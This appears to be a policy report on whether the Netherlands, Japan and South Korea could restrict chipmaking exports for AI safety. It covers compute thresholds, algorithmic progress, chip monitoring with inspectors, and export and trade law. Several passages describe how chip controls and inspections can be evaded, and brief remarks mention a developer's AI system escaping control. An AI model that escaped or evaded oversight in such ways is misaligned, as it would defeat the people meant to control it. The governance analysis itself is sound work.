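Scher and his co-authors calculate shorter times, 7.3 days for a run of 10²² and two years for one of 10²⁴. They assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic, which the H100 does about twice as fast. On their assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ would still take 200 years.

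The limit on clusters is meant to support the limit on training. Someone with sixteen chips could eventually reach the banned level, but it would take years, and others would have long surpassed the model by then. Linking many small clusters would get around the limit on clusters. If a hundred of them worked together as efficiently as one, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The draft therefore treats chips working on the same job as a single cluster, wherever they are, although inspectors might struggle to detect such coordination.

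Some published models have already passed the 10²⁴ threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and his co-authors chose a low number partly to leave room for better algorithms. Others who want strict limits would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals whose bans start at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations. The largest cluster they would leave unregulated ranges from 16 H100s to about 1,000. Three governments that are less worried would probably struggle to choose a limit, since even people who agree about the danger differ a thousandfold.

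### How fast better algorithms shrink the margin

The 500 years assume that training methods stay the same. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a constant factor each year, then sixteen H100s will be able to match today's 10²⁶ run with a single year's work after

log(500) ÷ log(yearly gain) years

The answer depends heavily on the yearly gain, and researchers disagree about it.

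Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares earlier models with the later model that matched them using the least computing. One way of weighting the results gives 60 times a year, though the author expects the true figure to be nearer 20 and puts the plausible range at 2 to 200.

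| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Time until a year on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 13 years |
| 2.7 times | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 6 years |
| 20 times | Catching up with earlier models, best guess | 2 years |
| 60 times | Catching up with earlier models, one weighted average | 18 months |

The catch-up rate is the most relevant one for an export control, because the worry is that once a large developer has built a dangerous model, someone with far fewer chips will reproduce it using whatever data and methods have since become available. If that rate is anywhere near 20-fold a year, ASML's refusal to sell a machine today might protect against today's most dangerous models for only a few years after the plant using that machine would have opened.

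Some evidence suggests that small clusters benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), to which Gundlach contributed, found that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Over ten years, the gain for large runs may have been 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10¹⁶ operations it could have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. Much of the progress came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and that switch helped larger models more.

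Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone with sixteen chips would then get only part of the benefit that a large company gets. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because sixteen H100s perform about 20 million times as many operations in a year as one of the experiments' 10¹⁶-operation runs.

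Most of these estimates also rely on models from before 2026. OpenAI has since published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More computing power could explain part of this. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that a researcher at METR, the AI evaluation group that published the analysis, thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the slower rates in the table are probably out of date. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it,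 but doubts this himself.

### Whether hardware limits are leaky proxies

Export controls on chips use computing power as a proxy for dangerous ability. Gupta and his co-authors argued in 2024 that the proxy had already failed. That November, the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then among the best open models, which it had trained on Nvidia's H20. The H20 is a weaker chip that American rules still allowed in China.

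Tencent did this with software. It used lower-precision numbers, spread the model across many chips, and divided it into specialised parts so that each calculation used only some of them. The H20's larger memory, 96 gigabytes against the usual H100's 80, also helped make up for its slower processing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a threshold based on chip speed is easy to get around. They add that Chinese companies stockpile, smuggle and rent the chips that the rules forbid.

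This is good evidence against judging chips one at a time by speed, but weaker evidence against limiting total computing power, because Tencent still needed many data-centre chips with fast connections between them. A limit on total computing power, or on HBM, would have affected the H20s too. Washington has since restricted HBM directly, which closes part of the gap in the controls.

Later evidence also supports the critics. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss the danger as companies turned to models that reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's figures partly support this warning. Mowshowitz points out that its pretraining loss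 barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

But pretraining has not stalled as Caputo thought it might, since loss is now falling faster than before. Companies are also spending as if computing power still matters a great deal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. That prediction relies on data from before AI did much AI research, and it could fail if AI can find better algorithms without many more chips.

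In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie reply to the critics that better algorithms usually help everyone. They argue that a developer with a thousand times as many chips can use the same improvements to stay ahead, then build defences before weaker developers reach a dangerous level.

Their reply works better for the rivalry rationale than for the safety rationale, because a lead over China can survive even if both countries improve quickly. A government that fears a catastrophe cares whether anyone reaches a dangerous level of capability at all, and a fixed limit on chips does less to prevent that each year as algorithms improve. Defences built by the leader might help against a group with a pathogen, but they would help much less if the leader lost control of its own system.

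### The largest developers are American

A neutral test of who might train a catastrophically dangerous system would apply first to the companies with the most computing power, most of which are American. The current controls are very hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because they restrict China while letting allied machines and memory supply American developers freely.

Suppose that the danger were proportional to computing power, that the United States had ten times as much as China, and that no other country mattered. Even if export controls stopped Chinese AI development completely, they would remove only

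1 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9 percent of the danger

If Chinese developers were five times as careless with each chip, China's share of the danger would rise to 5 ÷ (10 + 5), or a third. China would account for most of the danger only if they were more than ten times as careless. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out Amodei's argument that holding China back gives American companies room to slow down. That argument also depends on American restraint, so it can't justify controls on China alone either.

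Supporters of the current controls could answer that American developers accept outside evaluators and work under laws that a democratic government can tighten. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns oversight, so Chinese and American developers alike would pass or fail the test depending on whether they accepted that oversight. The Dutch government would also have to judge for itself whether American oversight was good enough, rather than assume it was because the United States is an ally.

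### Monitored access instead of refusal

If the goal is oversight, exporting countries need not refuse anyone who accepts it. ASML could keep supplying TSMC, and through it Nvidia and the American developers, as long as the resulting AI chips went where inspectors could monitor their use. Exporting countries would offer Chinese plants the same terms. This arrangement would also be a much smaller demand on Washington than a cut-off.

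Hendrycks and Belfield have already proposed ways to track where chips are. Monitored access also requires knowing what the chips are used for. Under the draft treaty, this would work as follows:

1. Monitoring begins at the plants that make the processors and HBM, and follows each AI chip through packaging and sale to a declared data centre.
2. The operator declares what jobs the chips are running.
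3. Inspectors check the declaration using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs to see whether the results match.
4. If inspectors cannot tell whether a use is allowed, the operator turns the chips off.

The treaty would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slower connections can make forbidden training impractical while leaving ordinary use possible.

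The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities on this scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Controls built into the chips could eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that versions able to resist a determined government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, monitoring requires inspectors on site, which neither the US nor the Chinese government would easily accept.

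Even governments that care only about China would gain something. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing export controls rely on officials being able to verify a chip's use after sale, detect its diversion through other countries and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls do not give officials these abilities.

Tracking chips from the plant is also much easier than finding them later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside, and at 40 percent use they would reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about nine and a half months. Perhaps a million of the 20.2 million advanced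 AI chips are unaccounted for.

Production tracking remains more workable as the danger threshold falls, because so few companies supply the necessary parts. This gives ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung a role in a safety regime even if their governments never refuse a sale. Those governments could require customers to record every AI chip they make with allied machines or memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) goes further, proposing that an international body classify buyers and decide how many chips each may have.

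However, monitoring can show that a developer is training the model it said it would train, but not that the model is safe. Scher and his co-authors would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they think nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they would instead limit the number of computing operations used in training. If monitored access came with no limit on training, an American or Chinese company could build a system that escaped control even under inspection.

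AI companies have begun to discuss limits that would track ability more closely than operation counts do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure and commit to stopping at agreed levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Loss falls when algorithms improve even if the number of chips stays the same, so it avoids part of the leaky-proxy problem. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later stages of training. Results from different companies are also hard to compare.

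A Dutch official deciding whether to license a lithography machine could not measure any of this, because the machine might make chips for ten years, for models that nobody has yet designed. But the official could make the licence and later servicing conditional on the plant selling its AI chips only to data centres that admit inspectors. The inspectors would then apply whatever limit on training governments had most recently agreed.

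## Whether Dutch, Japanese and Korean law allows safety-based controls

A Dutch official would need legal power to make an EUV licence depend on where the resulting AI chips went. Export control laws set out the purposes for which a government may restrict trade, and legislators wrote these laws mostly with weapons in mind. To test whether AI safety falls within those purposes, suppose that each government required a licence to export an EUV machine to any destination and gave the risk of an AI catastrophe as its only reason.

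Chip plants in Japan and South Korea use EUV machines, which neither country makes, and might one day sell them abroad. The same legal tests would apply to the immersion machines, materials and memory that the two countries make.

### EUV machines already need a licence

The European Union sets trade policy for its member states, so the Netherlands can restrict exports only where EU law allows it. The main law allowing this is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses). Exporting anything on its common list, Annex I, from the EU requires a licence. For items not on that list, Article 9 lets a member state add its own licence requirement to protect human rights or public security, which includes preventing terrorism.

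EUV machines appear to be on the common list, Annex I. The Dutch government was already refusing licences for them in 2019, four years before it had a national list of chipmaking machines. Its 2023 order covered machines using light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres only where Annex I did not. The current Dutch list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), includes no such machines, although according to its explanatory note the overall range of controlled products has not changed.

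Much of the hypothetical rule already exists in the Netherlands, and a minister could keep it without mentioning AI. Under Article 15, officials must consider "all relevant considerations" when deciding on a licence, including foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion. The word "including" leaves room for other reasons, so a refusal based on AI risk would probably be lawful if officials could explain how the particular sale added to the danger.

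The licence requirement could also remain after the Dutch government stopped supporting it, because the European Commission, not a Dutch minister, amends Annex I. But CSIS points out that a national government may approve every application it receives, so the requirement could stay in EU law for years without restricting any exports.

The requirement also does not cover every destination. Sending a machine to a plant in Ireland or Germany is not an export under EU law, and normally needs no licence unless the seller knows that the machine will go on to a country outside the Union. A general EU authorisation lets companies send most Annex I goods to a few friendly countries, including the United States and Japan, without individual licences. A safety rule that treated all foreign buyers alike would have to exclude EUV machines from that authorisation, and that decision is again up to the Commission.

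The Dutch have more freedom with the older immersion machines that remain on their national list. The Government of the Netherlands explained in 2024 that exporting these machines anywhere outside the EU requires a licence.

### What counts as public security

Article 9 would matter more for a new kind of machine that was not yet on the common list. If EUV machines were missing from it, the Dutch government would have to meet four conditions:

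1. The machine must be a dual-use item. An EUV machine qualifies because advanced chips have military uses, so even a rule about AI accidents would depend on the machine's military value.
2. The reason must be public security or human rights.
3. The government must notify the Commission and the other member states and give "the precise reasons" for the measure.
4. The restriction must be proportionate to the danger, as EU law generally requires.

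The 2023 Dutch order relies on public security, and its explanatory note in the Staatscourant counts international peace and stability among the interests at stake. The note to a safety-based order would have to discuss AI safety where this one discusses weapons, so the government could not conceal its reason.

EU judges have read "public security" broadly. In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (European Court of Justice, 1995), a German company wanted to sell Libya a vacuum-induction furnace. Germany refused an export licence because it feared that Libya would use such equipment in its missile programme. The German court suspected that the government was more worried about its reputation than about security, and asked the European Court whether EU law allowed the refusal.

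The European judges answered that it could, because they found that foreign policy and security are hard to separate and that a country's security depends closely on that of the wider international community. A serious disturbance to foreign relations, or to the peaceful coexistence of nations, could therefore affect public security. The same court had already held in *Criminal proceedings against Richardt* (1991) that public security includes both external and internal security.

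These rulings help the safety rationale because a catastrophe could count even if it began outside the Netherlands. An older case, *Campus Oil* (1984), helps more because the court accepted that a country's petroleum supply could be a matter of public security, partly because its inhabitants' survival might depend on it. If a fuel shortage can qualify, losing control of a very capable AI system probably can too, even if no missile or hostile government is involved.

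The reasoning in *Werner* would equally support controls adopted for other motives. For example, a Dutch government could argue that dropping the controls would seriously disturb its relations with the United States, and cite the same passage.

Misuse fits the wording of Article 9 better than loss of control does, since the article mentions terrorism. But a judge might find the connection between an EUV sale and a terrorist's pathogen too remote, because terrorists do not buy lithography machines. Loss of control is more closely connected to EUV sales, because the companies that train the largest models need chips made with EUV machines. If the government relied on loss of control, though, it would have to persuade the judge that public security covers accidents.

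Refusing a licence is likely to be harder to justify as proportionate than requiring one. According to an estimate in the Staatscourant, the paperwork for the 2023 order would cost companies only €20,000 to €54,000 a year. Refusing a single EUV machine would cost ASML vastly more. The minister said at the time that the order was drafted "as precisely as possible" to avoid disrupting chip production, according to the Government of the Netherlands. A refusal would be easier to defend if the buyer had rejected inspections, which are a milder way to reduce the same danger.

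Another possible legal basis is the protection of health. The general EU export rules let member states restrict exports to protect human health and life, and the dual-use regulation's provisions on unlisted goods leave that power intact. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits that purpose quite naturally. The Dutch chip orders rely on public security instead, so a government that chose health would be trying something new, and a court might object if it looked like a way around the dual-use rules.

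If the Netherlands listed a machine for safety reasons, other EU countries could use Article 10 to require a licence for the same item without creating their own lists. They would have to tell the exporter that the intended use raised a public security concern. This could stop some sales from moving to another member state, but each government would still decide for itself whether to require a licence.

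### Conditions on machines that have already shipped

The 2023 order lets the minister attach conditions to a licence, and withdraw it if the exporter breaks them or if foreign and security policy requires it. According to its explanatory note, conditions will mainly serve to make sure the goods arrive and the buyer uses them as declared. A condition that a plant sell its AI chips only to data centres that admit inspectors would go further, since it concerns what customers do with the plant's products. The government could argue that supplying uninspected data centres is a forbidden use of the machine, but that would stretch the rule.

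Withdrawing a licence also does little once the machine is running in Taiwan. The Dutch government could refuse the plant new machines and parts, but it would have much less power over the machines already there, especially if the owner resold them to a third country.

Enforcing such conditions through servicing is legally harder than it looked. Under Article 8 of the European Union's regulation, technical assistance needs a licence only if it relates to weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods. The article also exempts the minimum help needed to install, run, maintain or repair a machine that the government has licensed for export. An ASML engineer making a routine repair in a licensed plant would therefore normally be outside these controls.

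Spare parts are easier to restrict because they are goods. The Dutch order covers listed machines, their specially designed components and the technology needed to use them. An amendment in the Staatscourant (2025) added the Dutch Strategic Services Act to the order's legal basis from April 2025. That probably gives the government stronger legal grounds for controlling help that accompanies a machine, but according to CSIS, the Act mainly implements the EU's rules on services. It does not give the Netherlands a general power to stop repairs because of AI risk.

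### Japan's test of international peace and security

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. CSIS reports that the government can act alone under Article 48 if an export "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security". The government used this power for its 2023 rules on chipmaking equipment.

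The stated purpose of an export control matters in Japanese law. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court found that the government had unlawfully refused licences for goods bound for a trade exhibition in China. The government was following CoCom's embargo, but the Act then allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons. A 1987 revision, which followed the Toshiba scandal, added the Act's test of peace and security.

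An AI catastrophe could pass that test. A model that helped someone release a pathogen or disable several countries' power grids would threaten international security in the ordinary sense. Loss of control is again less obvious, because people usually associate "international peace and security" with conflict between states. But in 2014 the United Nations Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, and a Japanese minister could cite that as evidence that such a threat doesn't have to come from an enemy.

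The wording also gives officials a good deal of discretion, since they decide whether an export is likely to obstruct peace. Their decision would be easier to defend if it rested on an expert assessment or a serious incident rather than a minister's private fear. But Japan could put an EUV machine, an immersion machine or a photoresist on its own list without waiting for Wassenaar, Washington or the European Commission.

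Japan has been revising its export controls, though mainly with weapons in mind. In an interim report in April 2024, the trade ministry said the traditional framework was at a "turning point" and called for more flexible cooperation with other countries. In January 2025 the ministry added 42 organisations to its list of buyers that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and announced plans to control 21 more items, including chipmaking equipment. Officials also told CSIS they planned a separate list of military buyers. Poor safety practices would not put an AI developer on either list.

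### Why South Korea needs partners

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act gives the government less freedom to act alone. Article 19 lets the trade ministry decide which goods need export licences to protect international peace and security and national security. Until August 2024, the ministry could do so only in line with the international export control regimes. An amendment then added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation".

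CSIS explains that this could let South Korea control goods that a smaller group of countries has agreed to restrict, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. South Korea still seems unable to set controls alone, so a minister convinced that HBM was dangerous would have to find other governments that controlled it too.

South Korean law would probably allow the hypothetical rule for EUV machines, because the country's control lists already follow Wassenaar's and include some of these machines. A control on HBM would be harder to justify, because the American one did not come from any of the multilateral regimes. South Korea could argue that matching the American rule counts as multilateral cooperation, but it is unclear whether two countries would be enough. The argument would be much stronger if Japan or the Netherlands also listed HBM, even though neither is a major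 producer.

The old wording may have limited South Korea less than it seems. The country joined international export controls and sanctions on Russia in March 2022, more than two years before the amendment, so the government could evidently act with its allies when it wanted to.

South Korea has a separate law to keep industrial technology from leaking abroad, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. Companies working with any of 76 listed "national core technologies" must meet strict security requirements and need the ministry's approval to export the technology. The ministry also reviews foreign investment in these companies. The legislature widened the Act in January 2023 and strengthened it again in December 2024.

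Unusually, this Act does not require a link to weapons. An American industry association cited by CSIS says that South Korea has often used it to stop transfers to China that would hurt Korean competitiveness. It could therefore keep the know-how for making advanced memory out of foreign factories, which would slow the spread of AI chips as a side effect. But it protects technology more than finished products, so it is poorly suited to stopping a shipment of HBM. A government that used it purely for AI safety would also be using it for a purpose other than protecting competitiveness.

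### Accidents and controls on intended use

Lists of controlled goods are the most promising legal tool because they apply regardless of what a particular buyer plans to do. The allies' other powers are much less suited to addressing the risk of AI catastrophe.

| Power | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding goods to a list | Alone, for public security or human rights | Alone, for international peace and security | With a regime or partner countries |
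| Stopping unlisted goods because of their use | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Mainly weapons of mass destruction |
| Naming forbidden buyers | Only through EU sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | UN sanctions |
| Restricting services | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
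| Controlling goods made abroad with its technology | No real equivalent of the American rule | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

Under Article 4, the European catch-all control, an unlisted item needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be "intended" for one of the forbidden uses. A government could apply this to a plant that supplied a weapons laboratory, but not easily to a company that might lose control of its own model, because no developer intends to do that.

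The Netherlands and South Korea would also find it hard to blacklist a reckless AI developer. Without EU sanctions, which require every member state's agreement, the Netherlands could only refuse each licence separately. South Korea's list follows United Nations Security Council sanctions, and the United States and China would each probably veto sanctions on their own leading AI companies.

These limits would also restrict a policy aimed at China. German officials told CSIS that their export controls in principle apply to all countries, and that rules for a single country have to go through sanctions. A safety rule that didn't name a target country would fit European law better in this respect than a copy of the American controls on China.

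A safety rule would also apply only within the country that adopted it, so companies could move production abroad and foreign owners could resell machines to third countries. Governments could reduce the problem by adopting matching lists or by making buyers promise not to resell.

### The American reading of weapons of mass destruction

The United States filled a similar gap by interpreting existing law, so it did not have to wait for a new one. Its controls on what Americans do abroad had traditionally covered support for weapons of mass destruction, even when no American goods were involved. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security informed all American citizens and companies that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for such weapons and therefore required a licence.

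CSIS reports that the allies do not treat support for advanced chip production as related to weapons of mass destruction, so their controls on services do not cover it. The Dutch position is slightly less clear, because the explanatory note to the 2023 order says that advanced chips can contribute to developing such weapons. The Dutch government used that connection as a reason to list machines, but it did not treat every engineer who helps an advanced plant as supporting a weapons programme.

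If it did, it could do much more under existing law. Officials could tell ASML that unlisted goods for a particular plant might be for use in connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and require a licence for each. They could also require licences for technical assistance on the same basis, though the exemption for maintaining licensed machines would still limit this.

A version of this reading could support controls based on AI safety. If an advanced model can help a non-expert design a biological weapon, the equipment used to make that model's chips contributes to biological weapons in a broad sense. The Bureau mentioned this danger when it restricted HBM in December 2024. But the chain from a lithography machine to a chip, a model, a user and a pathogen is long, and nobody may know who the user will be when the machine is sold, so a European judge could reasonably doubt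 that the machine "may be intended" for a weapon.

This reading would not cover loss of control, and if the government was worried about loss of control, the official reason for the rule would be misleading. The reading would also be hard to apply only to China, because the most capable models are American. If advanced chips support biological weapons because of what AI can do, Dutch officials would have to explain why plants that supply American developers do not support them too.

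### World trade law

A rule that is lawful at home can still break the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the central treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI bans export restrictions other than duties, taxes and similar charges, and the text quoted in *Werner* expressly covers export licences.

A GATT panel applied this ban to Japanese chips in 1988. Japan had been monitoring its companies' export prices after an agreement with the United States, and some export licences took up to three months. The panel found that these delays were themselves an unlawful restriction. A licence that officials could refuse would almost certainly be a restriction too, so the hypothetical EUV rule would need an exception.

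**The security exception**, in Article XXI, lets a government take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It applies only in certain circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials, supplies for armed forces and an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruling on Russian limits on goods passing through Russia from Ukraine decided that judges could check whether such an emergency existed. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

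A dangerous confrontation over Taiwan might meet that description. The risk that American or Chinese researchers lose control of an AI system probably would not, if the governments were on good terms. The security exception therefore supports the rivalry rationale better than the safety rationale. Its support for the safety rationale would be weakest if relations with China improved, which is when the allies would need that support most. An AI attack that spread across borders and caused an international crisis could change that.

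**The health exception**, in Article XX, covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", even without an emergency or a hostile country. In a 2001 case about a French ban on asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges said that each country may choose its own level of protection and may rely in good faith on a respected minority view among scientists. The Dutch government would therefore not have to show that most AI researchers expected a catastrophe.

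A government defending a safety-based export control would have to show that it was necessary. Judges would weigh how much it reduced the danger against how much it restricted trade, and ask whether a milder measure would work. A blanket refusal to sell EUV machines could fail if tracking the AI chips made with them would give similar protection. China could also point out that the Dutch had not limited dangerous AI development at home, and that the same machines could go to a German plant without an export licence.

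Article XX also forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. If ASML could supply a Taiwanese plant whose customers rejected safety inspections, the Netherlands could not easily justify blocking sales to a Chinese plant for the same reason. An inspection test would be much easier to defend, as long as Chinese buyers could pass it and American customers could fail it.

Even a successful WTO challenge might not end a control quickly. The WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019, which lets a losing government stall many cases by appealing. The European Union, Japan and China have agreed on a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves, so China could still get a final ruling against a Dutch or Japanese rule. That would probably take years, and a government that believed the AI danger was real might accept retaliation in the meantime.

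### Japan's restrictions on South Korea in 2019

A 2019 dispute between Japan and South Korea shows how much these legal limits matter. In July, Japan began requiring individual licences to ship three chipmaking materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresist. It also decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners.

Japan said it had security concerns about how South Korea managed sensitive goods. The South Korean government saw the measures as retaliation for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour. It took the dispute to the WTO that September, arguing among other things that Japan had broken the ban on export restrictions.

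The WTO set up a panel in 2020. In March 2023, as relations improved, Japan eased the restrictions, which had lasted almost four years, and South Korea withdrew its complaint. The panel never ruled, so the case does not settle whether doubts about another country's export controls can justify a restriction under the security exception.

Japanese law is flexible. It let the trade ministry tighten licensing for a friendly democracy within days, without an agreement with other suppliers. A minister who sincerely feared AI could use the same discretion for a safety rule.

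Japan eventually lifted its export restrictions on South Korea because relations between the two countries improved, not because world trade law forced it to. By then, Japanese suppliers had weakened the restrictions by moving production to South Korea. A safety-based control could fail in the same way, even if no court found it unlawful.

The dispute also suggests that timing affects whether other governments believe a security justification. Japan gave its reasons during a quarrel about something else, and South Korea did not believe them. If the allies first mentioned AI safety just as the case against China was weakening, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that safety was an excuse for keeping the same controls. The allies would be more credible if they adopted the safety test while the rivalry still justified the controls, and applied it to a friendly buyer at least once.

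### Whether law or political will is the first obstacle

In the Netherlands, the first obstacle to refusing EUV export licences on AI safety grounds is political rather than legal. The licence requirement already exists, and officials have wide discretion over individual sales. A minister would face a legal obstacle first when trying to stop routine servicing, name forbidden buyers or require licences for EUV shipments to the United States.

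Those gaps could take a long time to close. The European Commission ordered a review of its export controls in 2011, and the resulting regulation took effect in 2021, much weaker than the first draft. Another ten-year revision would do little against a danger that some AI developers expect within months or a few years. The Dutch government would have to rely on national lists and licence decisions to act sooner.

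In Japan, the first obstacle to almost any control on goods is political will. The Act's security test is broad, and the government has relied on that test alone. Japan would need new legal powers mainly to restrict services or production abroad. It can change its law quickly after a shock, as it did in 1987, but an AI danger that has not yet harmed anyone may not create the same urgency.

Of the three countries, only South Korea has laws that could stop a determined minister at the start, because a new control on HBM seems to need partner countries. Once other supplier countries adopted the same control, this obstacle would shrink and the decision would be largely political. A Dutch or Japanese safety rule that included HBM could therefore help South Korea to act, even if the Netherlands and Japan had little HBM to withhold.

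## Whether the governments share a view of AI risk

The legal powers described above are of little use for AI safety unless ministers believe AI is dangerous, and coordinated controls require several governments to believe this at once. On paper they already do, since in November 2023 the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, as did the United States, Britain and China. The signatories warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

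The declaration did not mention chips. The United States had tightened its chip controls on China two weeks earlier, and China still attended the summit. Since then, the governments have diverged on how seriously to take AI risk.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from over 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the statement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

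A British government spokesperson said the Paris summit statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. The United States gave no official reason for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted, though CSIS reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

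Most of the Paris statement was about openness, ethics and narrowing digital divides, so signing it is poor evidence that a government feared a catastrophe. Britain refused to sign even though it was probably more worried about dangerous AI than many of the governments that signed, so refusal is also poor evidence that a government was unworried.

The American vice president, JD Vance, was much clearer. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes him as opening by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's four priorities as keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making AI good for workers. Adamson and Madhani (2025) describe a widening three-way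 rift between the United States, Europe and China.

Vance said the future of AI would be won by building, including plants for "the chips of the future", and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Washington Times (2025). He warned that buying cheap technology from an authoritarian supplier meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. He also promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to extend those protections.

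Vance asked allies to help with chip controls in the same speech in which he dismissed the safety rationale. An ally that agreed with him would have a reason to keep chips from China but not from a careless American company. He may also have underestimated how much help he needed. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him saying that the United States "possesses all components across the full AI stack", but American AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory.

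### From safety to security and standards

Within days of the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious misuse of AI, such as for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept researching whether people could lose control of AI systems.

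In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The Center would study "demonstrable risks". His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not include loss of control. The Center would also look for hidden weaknesses and malign influence in foreign AI systems.

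Misuse therefore remained an official concern after both name changes, but the official American account of AI's dangers no longer included loss of control. This focus on misuse makes AI policy easier to fit with export controls on China, because officials can blame misuse on an enemy.

Washington's agreements with Asian allies follow the American approach. In late October 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea, a day apart. The agreements provide for stricter enforcement of controls on sensitive technology. They also provide for cooperation on measurement and standards between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI safety institutes that Japan and South Korea each set up in 2024.

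These two kinds of cooperation could support each other. If an institute tested a model and found it dangerous, it could tell licensing officials roughly how much computing power the model took to train. The officials could then decide which exports would help someone build another. The agreements do not give the institutes this role. They also promote exports of American AI to friendly countries, some of which might be restricted by a safety rule that applied equally to all countries.

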